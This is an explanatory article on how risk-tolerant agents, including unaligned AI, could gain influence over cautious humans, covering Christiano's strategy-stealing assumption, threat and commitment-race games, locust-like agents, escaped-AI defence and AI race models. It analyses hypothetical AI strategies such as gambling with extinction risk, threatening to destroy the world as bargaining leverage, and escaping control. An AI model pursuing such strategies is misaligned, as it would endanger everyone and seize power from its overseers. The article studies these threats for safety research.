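# Recklessness: how risk-tolerant agents could gain influence over cautious humans

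## Christiano's argument, and why he thinks recklessness is a minor problem

In the literature on advanced artificial intelligence, recklessness is the willingness to run catastrophic risks because one's values give little or no weight to the catastrophe. If people build some AI systems that share their goals and others that do not, recklessness could affect who decides what becomes of the world. An agent that does not care whether the world survives can follow plans that everyone else would refuse, and some of those plans may succeed. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, raised this possibility in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He gave it three short paragraphs and judged it a minor problem.

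The post opens with a simple case in which unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans will then get to use at least 99% of the universe for things they like. They would get less if the AI were better than they are at turning a small holding into a large one. Christiano's first guess is that it would not be, for a reason he takes from another researcher, Jessica Taylor.

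### Why 99% of the resources should bring 99% of the influence

Taylor's argument concerns unit-sum games, in which each player picks an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares may also depend on some unknown fact about the world, but they are never negative and always add up to one. A player can therefore gain only if another loses, and no action can destroy the prize. Taylor also assumes that the game is symmetric, meaning that if players swap actions, their shares swap in the same way. No player therefore has a built-in advantage.

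Suppose the world's resources are divided equally among a hundred players, one AI and ninety-nine humans. Each human can follow the same plan as the AI, making any random choices in it independently. All hundred players are then in the same position, so they have the same expected share of the prize. Since the shares add up to one, each player expects a hundredth, and the humans together expect ninety-nine hundredths. In general, a coalition with a fraction (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure at least that fraction of the prize in expectation. Because k must be a whole number, a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can count on only half the prize in expectation.

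The ninety-nine players don't need to cooperate with one another, which helps the argument because large groups of people are bad at cooperating. But they do need to know the AI's plan and be able to carry it out from their own starting positions. In the real world, a good plan depends on who already owns which land and factories, so the players have to copy a general method for turning their circumstances into resources.

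Christiano connects this game to the real world through what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that wins similar flexible influence. Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later what to use it for, and money is the clearest example. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and an AI that works for people can make the same investments, and the only difference is who owns the money. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they want in the very long run, whereas the paperclip AI does.

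"Stealing" is a game theory term and doesn't involve spying. Christiano explained in the comments under the post that an aligned AI would find its strategy by the same procedure the unaligned AI used. So a cautious group may know the winning strategy and still decline to use it, which is when recklessness could matter.

Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to act on, though not strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and recklessness is the eighth. The 23 readers who answered a poll on the post's page were more doubtful. They gave probabilities from 5% to 75% that the approximation is good enough, with a median of 28%, and only five gave 50% or more.

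### What a reckless agent can do

In the real world, unlike in a unit-sum game, one agent might lose the prize for everyone. Christiano allows for this early in the post. He thinks present decisions affect the long run mostly by shifting weight between different agents' preferences, and he names extinction as the exception.

Christiano's passage on recklessness covers two kinds of strategy. The first is using productive technology that might destroy the world. For example, a new manufacturing method might bring large profits and a small chance of killing everyone. An agent indifferent to that outcome would use the method for the profits, while a cautious agent would not. The second is making a commitment that helps in bargaining but puts part of the future at risk. A party that binds itself to wreck some region of the universe unless its rivals give way may win concessions from them. If the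 rivals refuse, or have bound themselves in the same way, the party must carry out the threat and the region is lost. Anyone who cares about the region will hesitate to make such a commitment. Christiano says that he usually thinks about dangerous technologies one at a time, as extinction risks in their own right, and that reckless agents can make the danger from them worse.

A civilisation with no competitors would lose very little by being cautious. Christiano observes elsewhere in the post that human decisions change the date of space colonisation by decades, while the astronomical events that limit what anyone can reach take billions of years. A civilisation that forgoes a dangerous shortcut therefore loses almost none of the universe through the delay itself, but it loses influence to any competitor that takes the shortcut.

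### Accident against intent

Christiano thinks recklessness "isn't a big deal" because someone trying to wipe out humanity seems far more likely to cause extinction than someone who is merely careless. He grants that fewer people are trying, but doubts that they are rare enough to make carelessness the larger risk. The risk from each group is the number of people in it times the chance that each of them causes extinction. If a deliberate attempt is a thousand times likelier to cause extinction than a careless project, careless people must outnumber those trying by more than a thousand to one before accidents become the larger risk. He adds that this depends on technology and could change, and that he could easily be wrong about it already.

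The writer Wei Dai replied in the comments that, by this reasoning, people who want extinction are a separate problem that the list of eleven leaves out. Some people favour extinction, for example as a way to end suffering, and they could build AI with that aim. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and that the case may deserve separate treatment.

Expert opinion gives the comparison some support, though the evidence is thin. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. They asked about weapons and accidents separately only for molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom. The median guess for human extinction was 5% from the weapons and 0.5% from the single biggest accident. For a disaster with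 at least a billion deaths, the figures were 10% and 1%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

More recent work on AI points the same way. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to describe how AI might kill every human being. They began with the hypothesis that no conclusive scenario exists, and concluded that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible. None of their scenarios "could happen by accident", Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), since an AI would need, among other things, to make extinction its objective. But he also thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with everything it needed, perhaps unintentionally. This complicates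 the comparison, because the AI would kill deliberately even if its developer never intended to build such a system. A developer who is indifferent to the risk is more likely to make that mistake.

Other cases are just as hard to place. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios in which all or almost all humans die into five classes. One class involves no intent to kill, and the other four involve intent by states, institutions, individuals or AI. If a government starts a war to defeat one enemy and the war kills nearly everybody, they count the result as intentional, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. Yet nobody in that war was trying to cause extinction, and the government's acceptance of that risk is much closer to recklessness than to the deliberate extinction Christiano has in mind. The 5%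 for nanotechnology weapons in the 2008 survey presumably includes wars of this kind, so it overstates the risk from people who want extinction. In Critch and Tsimerman's example of extinction without intent, people die as a side effect of industrial progress, not because a gamble goes wrong.

The number of actors may also be a poor guide to risk. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled biological risk as a chain of steps that an actor must complete, in a world with a few very powerful actors and a great many weak ones. If an event occurs in their model, a powerful actor probably caused it, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. These results depend on assumed distributions of power and success, so they show only what could happen. They have mixed implications for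 Christiano's argument. A handful of people who want extinction could be very dangerous if they were powerful, but the most powerful actors today are governments and large companies, which have little reason to want extinction and many opportunities to be careless.

### From extinction risk to influence

Christiano's reason bears directly on how much extinction risk reckless agents add. But the strategy-stealing assumption concerns how influence is divided if the world survives, and reckless agents could gain a large share of that influence even if they add little extinction risk.

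Suppose an AI holds 1 unit of resources and humans hold 99, and a hypothetical technology multiplies its user's resources by ten but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If only the AI uses it, the world probably survives, and the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9%, with 10 units against the humans' 99. If the humans copy the AI in the way Taylor's proof describes, as 99 separate groups that each run the risk independently, resources return to the old proportions, but the chance that the world survives all 100 gambles is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If extinction counts as a share of zero, humans can expect about 90% of the future when they abstain and 36% when they copy, so they do better to abstain even though the AI's share grows. This conclusion depends on each group adding its own risk. If the humans developed the technology once and shared it, the world would face two gambles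 instead of 100, and their expected share would be about 97%.

On a charitable reading, Christiano thinks such technologies hardly exist. If accidents almost never cause extinction, few productive strategies carry a serious risk of it, so cautious humans can use nearly all of them. If the risk in the example were one in a million instead of 1%, a hundred gambles would carry a combined risk of about one in ten thousand. Humans could copy the AI and keep essentially all of their 99%.

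This reading is reasonable, but it holds only if accidents are rare in absolute terms, and Christiano argues only that they are rare compared with deliberate extinction. An accident could be ten times less likely than an attack and still likely enough to keep careful people away from a valuable technology. Guesses about accidents also reflect the habits of the people who now do dangerous work, most of whom want to live and avoid the worst options. An agent without that motive might have a much higher accident rate. Cautious people also turn down many risks that fall far short of extinction. In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, the median estimate for the chance of a nanotechnology accident with a million deaths was 5%, ten times the figure for extinction. The argument about accidents doesn't apply to the bargaining commitments, since a party can sacrifice part of the universe without killing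 everyone.

### Stopping the minority

Christiano gives a second defence in a single sentence of his conclusion. A large coalition of humans can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it. With 99% of the resources, humans could ban the dangerous technology and enforce the ban, which would remove both the extinction risk and the AI's gain. Taylor's work contains a formal counterpart, in which a majority can take almost the whole prize in some symmetric unit-sum games. In her example, players choose among many actions, and only those who match the most popular choice receive anything. The majority picks an action at random and all its members play it, while outsiders can only guess which one it is.

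This is the stronger of the two defences in the case that Christiano describes, but it requires more of the humans. The ninety-nine groups could each copy the AI separately, but to shut it out they must agree on what to do, and to stop a reckless project they must also notice it before the gamble takes place. Lukas Finnveden gave a reason to expect trouble with this in another comment on the post. Avoiding extinction is a public good, and small groups have less incentive to contribute to it than large ones, although they benefit just as much. Small groups may therefore show less restraint than large ones and end up with more than their share. If humans are divided into ninety-nine groups, each group faces the same temptation as the AI.

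### Three reasons for running the risk

A human group that gave in to this temptation might value survival as much as anyone. It would not have reckless values. An actor with reckless values knows the odds, has no rival to fear, and goes ahead because it gives the catastrophe little weight. Reckless values are also different from an appetite for risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AIs that would choose $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100. An AI could have that preference about money and still not care whether people live.

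Misjudgement differs from recklessness. A laboratory director may fear a catastrophe but still run the risk because she thinks the chance is one in a million when it is one in a hundred. If someone convinces her of the true figure, she stops. A director under competitive pressure may know the true figure and fear the outcome, but go ahead because she expects a rival to use the technology if she does not. Better information will not stop her, but a ban that also binds the rival might.

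The three can look alike from outside, and one project may involve all of them, but they have different effects on who holds power. If only the AI is reckless, it gains influence relative to the humans, who don't use the technology. If misjudgement or competitive pressure leads the humans to use the technology too, they keep their 99% for as long as the world survives, but the world is less likely to survive.

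## The case that reckless agents gain a lasting advantage

If reckless agents can gamble more than once and the world survives, their gains compound, so even a tiny minority can become the most powerful actor in the world.

In an invented case with much worse odds than the 1% gamble described earlier, a reckless agent holds 1 unit of the world's resources and a cautious bloc holds 99. Each gamble has a 20% chance of destroying everything and otherwise multiplies the gambler's holdings by ten. If the agent gambles twice while the bloc doesn't gamble, the world has a 64% chance of surviving (0.8 × 0.8). If it survives, the agent holds 100 of the world's 199 units, just over half. The bloc's prospects depend on how it responds, and the table counts ruin as a share of zero.

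| What the bloc does | Chance the world survives | Bloc's share if it survives | Bloc's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 64% | 50% | 32% |
| Copies both gambles | 41% | 99% | 41% |
| Prevents the agent's gambles | 100% | 99% | 99% |

In the second row, the bloc gambles twice as a single body. Its risks are independent of those in the agent's two gambles, so the world has to survive four gambles in total. As in the earlier example, the danger would be far greater if 99 separate groups copied the agent instead.

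A bloc that cares only about its share and can't stop the agent should copy it. But most people also want the world to survive whoever controls it, and copying cuts the chance of survival from 64% to 41%. Suppose the bloc places part of its total value on survival itself and the rest on its share. With these numbers, it prefers to abstain once survival makes up more than about 27% of the total, even though abstaining means losing half the world.

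Prevention is far better for the bloc than abstaining or copying, even when it is unreliable. If a failed attempt leaves the bloc no worse off than abstaining, even an attempt with a 15% chance of success is better than copying. But the bloc has to act early, because after two successful gambles the agent is as strong as the bloc, which no longer has a majority's power to stop it. A third success would give the agent 91% of the world.

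These results assume shared ruin, in which a failed gamble destroys everyone. Under private ruin it destroys only the gambler, as when an investor goes bankrupt. If the bloc then abstains, there is a 36% chance that the agent destroys itself and leaves the bloc with everything, so the bloc's expected share rises to 68%. The bloc can do better by splitting into 99 groups that gamble separately. About 63 of them will survive with a hundred units each, and by Taylor's argument the bloc can again expect 99% of the total. Copying fails to cancel the reckless agent's advantage under shared ruin only because each new gambler endangers all the others.

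### A threat that nobody carries out

A cautious player can also lose influence without anyone taking a risk. Wei Dai, who questioned Christiano in the comments on the 2019 post, later devised a small game that shows how. At most one of its two players, A and B, can win.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

Player A wants to win but is fairly content if player B does. B considers A's victory as bad as ruin for both. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance of ruin for both. Surrendering gives B the victory. If A passes, B has the same three options with the roles reversed. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

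Working backward from B's turn solves the game. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this, so it expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it passes. It expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 if it presses, and surrendering gives it 2 for certain. A therefore surrenders at once, and B gets everything it wants without anyone pressing the button.

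The result depends on B's indifference to ruin. If B, like A, valued its rival's victory at 2, passing would be worth 2.5 to B and pressing only 1.8, so both players would pass and each could expect 2.5. A can't make the same threat back, because B knows that A would rather surrender than press.

Peace also depends on A having the chance to surrender before B acts. If B moved first, it would expect A to pass, so it would press the button and run the 40% risk. A would be better off if it could promise to surrender later, but B would have no reason to believe the promise.

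The game best describes rivals who can tolerate each other's victory. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, A would press the button itself. Likewise, cautious humans might well start the gamble if they expected an unaligned AI to leave them almost nothing.

Wei Dai concluded that strategy-stealing fails when a game isn't unit-sum, and he found it odd that people working on AI safety rely on the idea when technological races clearly aren't unit-sum. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the contest becomes mostly unit-sum once people have almost completely solved alignment, at least for those who care mainly about resources in the very long run. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads, destroying everything it reaches. He also thought the parties could probably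 negotiate to avoid wasteful conflict. Wei Dai answered that negotiation is easy in his game too, but the cautious player still loses because only the other player can credibly threaten to burn down the world.

Another participant defended strategy-stealing as a way of finding problems. On this view, people who invoke it want to know the specific reasons it fails in a given situation and how much each one matters, and they don't treat it as a theorem. By this participant's count, only two of Christiano's eleven failures come from breaking the unit-sum condition. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show how large those two failures are, one of which is recklessness.

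### Racing to commit

Reckless agents could also gain an advantage by using threats to bargain. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines a world where 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority cannot copy the threat. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem is, though he could imagine it being a big deal.

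If the majority gives in, it keeps half the world for certain. If it refuses, it keeps 99% if the minority is bluffing and nothing if the threat is real. A majority that cares only about its share should therefore give in once it thinks the threat is more than about 49% likely to be real. This threshold falls as the majority cares more about the world's survival, and is about 25% if it puts half of its total value on survival.

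Threats are most useful to whoever makes them first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes how agents that choose purely by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about, give in to credible threats and make threats whenever they expect the victim to yield. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve or crash. Each driver therefore wants to do it first, and if both do it at once they crash.

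The danger exists even without malice. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish bullying severely but define it by different standards of a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as an attack, and their commitments lock them into war. He argues that even intelligent agents could fail to foresee this, because the pressure to commit early leads them to commit before they have thought enough. To the objection that such fights are rare among people, he replies that an AI could bind itself simply by changing its own code, that its threats might be more credible, and that its victims might find it harder to retaliate. He wasn't certain that the problem is a big one.

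Kokotajlo's commitment race can trap cautious agents as well as reckless ones, but it favours those who fear a crash least. An agent that cares about the result has a reason to learn more about its rival before committing, while an agent that doesn't care can commit at once. One later proposal would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which the agent that made it could confirm or withdraw it based on what others had decided. This would help agents who want to avoid a crash, but a reckless agent whose advantage comes from being unlikely to back down would have little reason to accept the delay.

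### Rivals who do not mind the damage

In a public talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems he thinks people often confuse. The first is a contest that leaves every participant worse off than necessary, such as an arms race in which both sides would rather keep smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination can prevent many such contests, because everyone wants them to stop. The second is a rival that doesn't mind the damage, where coordination can't help in the same way.

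His main example is a "locust-like" agent, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn nearly everything there to reach the next one 1% sooner. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would agree to a truce, since it needs the galaxy for paperclips, but a locust would refuse because it wants to burn galaxies. Locusts would still have some reason to avoid shared ruin, since the end of the universe would also end their growth, but they don't count waste as a loss.

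In Carlsmith's less exotic examples, the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, or create risks that only some agents will accept. He warns that the success of liberal societies over the past hundred years is weak evidence about which of all possible political systems would compete best. Agents that reflect less may also pull ahead, even when they are wrong by their own standards. Such an agent might never ask whether its strategy causes great suffering, though it would be appalled to learn that it does. This is closer to misjudgement than to reckless values, but the agent may gain a great deal before it notices the mistake.

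His answer is to prevent such agents from arising or growing strong enough to matter. He thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of such prevention, at least against locust-like values, but he finds the prospect frightening. A power able to suppress every dangerous competitor could itself become totalitarian, or end growth and discovery. The 99% figure in the worked example doesn't account for these possible harms.

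### How much a reckless agent could win in space

How much locusts could take depends on whether burning more resources wins more territory. Wei Dai offered a simple model in which it does. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by spending what they own. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with 0.5 − a + a/(a + b). A does best where b/(a + b)² = 1, and because the players are alike, both spend 0.25. Each burns half of its property and finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy, when each could have had almost a whole one if both had spent very little.

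Neither player gains on the other in this version, but B pulls ahead if it cares only about new territory. B then spends its whole 0.5, and A's best reply is to spend about 0.21. A finishes with 0.59 of a galaxy, counting what it kept and what it won, while B finishes with 0.71, all of it newly won.

Greenblatt doubts that extra spending would achieve much, because he thinks a civilisation could use a tiny fraction of its resources to send enormous numbers of probes at close to the maximum possible speed. Another commenter added that once probes travel at very nearly the speed of light, going slightly faster brings almost no benefit. Wei Dai largely accepted the point about speed but suggested that a civilisation could still gain by sending more ships, including warships.

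Greenblatt also puts the chance that space favours defenders at roughly 80%. Distances are vast, so whoever reaches a place first could hold it with far smaller forces than an attacker would need. On that basis he estimates that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. He acknowledges that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets, and that attackers might be able to set off destructive chain reactions. Based on what he has heard from well-informed people, he thinks there is about a 40% chance that agents in our universe could trigger something like vacuum decay. He excludes this from his 80% because it wins nobody any resources, but an agent could still use it as a threat.

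Strong defences protect territory that someone already holds, so they don't help people who arrive late. Greenblatt himself lists a rush to launch probes as one way that people who want time to reflect could lose out. Cautious people might not go at all. As *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out, defensive AI may answer to companies, police forces, militaries or governments. Their leaders may oppose colonising space or have no mandate to do it. An advantage for defenders would then help the reckless agent keep what it took first.

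### Defenders who hesitate

A similar reluctance could matter long before anyone reaches another star. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AI would often fail to protect the world from AI that has escaped control. Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust even well-behaved AI enough to let it do what defence requires. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem.

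The measures that Byrnes thinks might work are extreme. They include forcibly preventing anyone from building artificial general intelligence, and relying for defence on friendly AI that people could no longer correct. He thinks they are unlikely, in part because responsible actors would be reluctant to use such AI aggressively. This weakens the argument that the majority could simply stop the minority, because a majority with enough power to prevent a gamble may still decide that the necessary methods are too dangerous or too brutal.

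In a related online discussion, one participant feared that the worst actors would be the first to use AI for all-out exponential growth, because better people would hesitate to turn the moon, let alone the earth, over to military and industrial production. Another replied that growth helps defenders as much as attackers. That is true of defenders who choose to grow, but the first participant feared that they would choose not to. If two sides start equal and one doubles its resources every year while the other waits, the first will be about a thousand times larger after a decade.

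### Why small groups gain from other people's caution

In a comment on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Finnveden says that small groups have less reason to show restraint. In the worked example, an actor that holds a fraction s of the world and gambles once has an expected share of 0.8 × 10s/(1 + 9s), counting ruin as zero. The gamble therefore raises the actor's expected share only if s is below 7/9, or about 78%.

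A single bloc with 99% of the world would never start gambling to increase its share, since one gamble would lower its expected share to about 80%. A group with 1% could raise its expected share to about 7% by gambling. Its gamble puts the whole world at risk, but the other groups own 99% of what it might destroy.

Concern for survival can outweigh this temptation. With the same numbers, a group holding 1% or less of the world will refuse the gamble if survival makes up more than about a quarter of what it values. Most people probably value survival that much and would refuse if they believed the 20% figure, but an AI that cared only about its share would accept. Some agents might even welcome part of the damage. Finnveden notes that a group may want others to have fewer resources, which gives it a reason to shrink the total.

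## The case that competition matters more than reckless values

Most of the danger may come from competitive pressure, which would remain even if every actor in the race wanted the world to survive. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider a race between the United States and China to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They argue that each country could lower its safety standards to keep up with the other, and that humans might then lose control of the AI, an outcome neither government wants. They also think China does not yet appear committed to such a race, so the United States could provoke the race it fears losing.

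### A race between teams that all fear disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) formalized the argument in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The highest score wins, so a less capable team can win by being less careful. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

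Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. All teams have the same enmity, and none of them gains anything from a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level. If nobody knows how capable any team is, all n teams choose the same safety level s. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) exceeds 1, the teams choose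 full safety.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to worry only about the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is how much less it values a safe win by the leader than its own. Overtaking is better for the runner-up only when s is above Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%.

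The table applies their formulas with µ = 1, so the largest possible capability advantage is worth as much as abandoning safety altogether.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

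In these cases, extra teams and extra enmity both make disaster more likely. More information does too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams are safest when they don't even know their own capability. Extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take safety risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) later modelled military technology races in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects, partly because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

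High enmity is hard to distinguish from recklessness, because a team with e = 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster, as does player B in Wei Dai's button game. The columns for e = 1 are therefore weak evidence that reckless values don't matter. Mild enmity provides better evidence. If five teams know each other's capabilities and value a rival's success at 0.9 times their own, the chance of disaster is still about 22%. Those teams barely mind losing, but when two of them are nearly equal in capability, each can gain by being slightly less careful than the other.

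Economists have reached a similar result in a different way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

### Whether a worse catastrophe would stop the race

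Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse possible catastrophe won't make rivals hold back. In a simplified version of the model, the first player to deploy AGI has a probability p of ruining everyone, with a loss of D to each player. The first player expects (1 − p) times the prize, minus p × D. The second expects almost no prize but the same loss, p × D. The advantage of being first is therefore about (1 − p) times the prize, which doesn't depend on D. Players who are sure that someone will deploy will each try to be first, however large D is. Tan also finds that a larger D widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

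That result depends on each player believing that the other won't wait. If both might wait, D matters a lot, because waiting could avoid the ruin altogether. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

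*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how firms might show restraint even during a race. In its model, two firms continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race, or they can pace themselves by waiting for safety research to catch up. At low risk, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, either can be an equilibrium, and at high risk, racing no longer is.

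Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Suppose also that profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and that safety advances half as fast as racing firms do. Two equally capable firms then earn more if both keep pace with safety than if both race, once the risk exceeds 5% a year. They may still race when the risk is somewhat higher, because each expects the other to.

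These firms care about disaster only as a loss of profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for the rest of society would make pacing easier. In their model, then, fear of disaster can restrain rivals who have time to respond to each other, which counts against the strongest version of the case for competition. But pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks the truce can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

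### Developers who bear their own disasters

Unsafe behaviour can also spread when a disaster harms only the developer responsible. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which an unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions, but may lose its gains to a setback. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than the income along the way, unsafe play spreads if the chance of a setback is below 1 − 1/(3s). But if that chance is above 1 − 1/s, developers would do better if they all played safe. With s = 1.5, unsafe play therefore spreads against their collective interest when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%.

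A short calculation gives the limits. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and earnings are measured over the time a safe developer needs to finish. Two safe developers split the prize and earn 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers also split it but finish 1.5 times as fast, so they earn 0.75 each before setbacks. When an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe developer earns 1.5 before setbacks and the safe one earns nothing. Against an even mix of opponents, safe play therefore averages 0.25, while unsafe play averages 1.125 times the chance of avoiding a setback. Unsafe play does better when that chance is above about 22%.

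In this model, each developer bears the full loss from its own disaster, but many still take the risk because the fastest wins the prize. Han and colleagues report that the conditions stay the same if race participants share the setback. The conditions change in a very long race, where steady income matters more than the prize and safe play usually does better. They also depend on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found much less unsafe play when a few developers had many connections and most had few.

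### The unilateralist's curse

Actors with identical values can run a catastrophic risk even when there is no prize to win. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several actors who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value with some error, so whoever judges it most favourably decides for all of them. In one of their examples, nineteen countries decide against cooling the planet with sulphate particles, but a twentieth goes ahead.

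Suppose five laboratories could each release a technology that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty laboratories, it would be 88%. Misjudgement alone creates this risk, since the laboratories agree about what matters and none of them is selfish or careless. Real laboratories read much of the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, which would bring the figure for five closer to 10%.

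A majority vote would almost eliminate the problem, since the chance that three or more of the five are wrong is under 1%. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that actors pool their evidence, defer to existing institutions, or demand a higher estimated benefit before acting alone. They admit that such conformity may not have been beneficial in the past, since lone dissenters began much of what people now regard as progress. In his *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) adds that institutions such as treaty negotiations and drug trials already limit the curse in many fields. He expects it to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he considers future AI an example of all three.

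Differences in risk tolerance make the curse worse. Suppose four of the five laboratories would never release the technology, while the fifth accepts more risk and has a 50% chance of releasing it. The average chance per laboratory is still 10%, but the overall chance of a release rises from 41% to 50%. Pooling evidence also becomes a less reliable remedy, because it corrects only misjudgement.

### An experiment with paired players

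*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of people played companies in a technology race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later one. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

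Winners and tied players, but not losers, then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

These rules strongly reward a small amount of cheating. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 units, even when the maximum risk is 90%. But if both always choose Unsafe with the same maximum risk, each can expect only about 7 units.

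Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant relationship. The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward.

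The researchers added the 10% version later, and players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other versions is statistically significant in simple comparisons but not in the main regressions. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69% of the participants in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

The more striking results come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. In another, which allowed each pair of players its own baseline, the estimated effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance.

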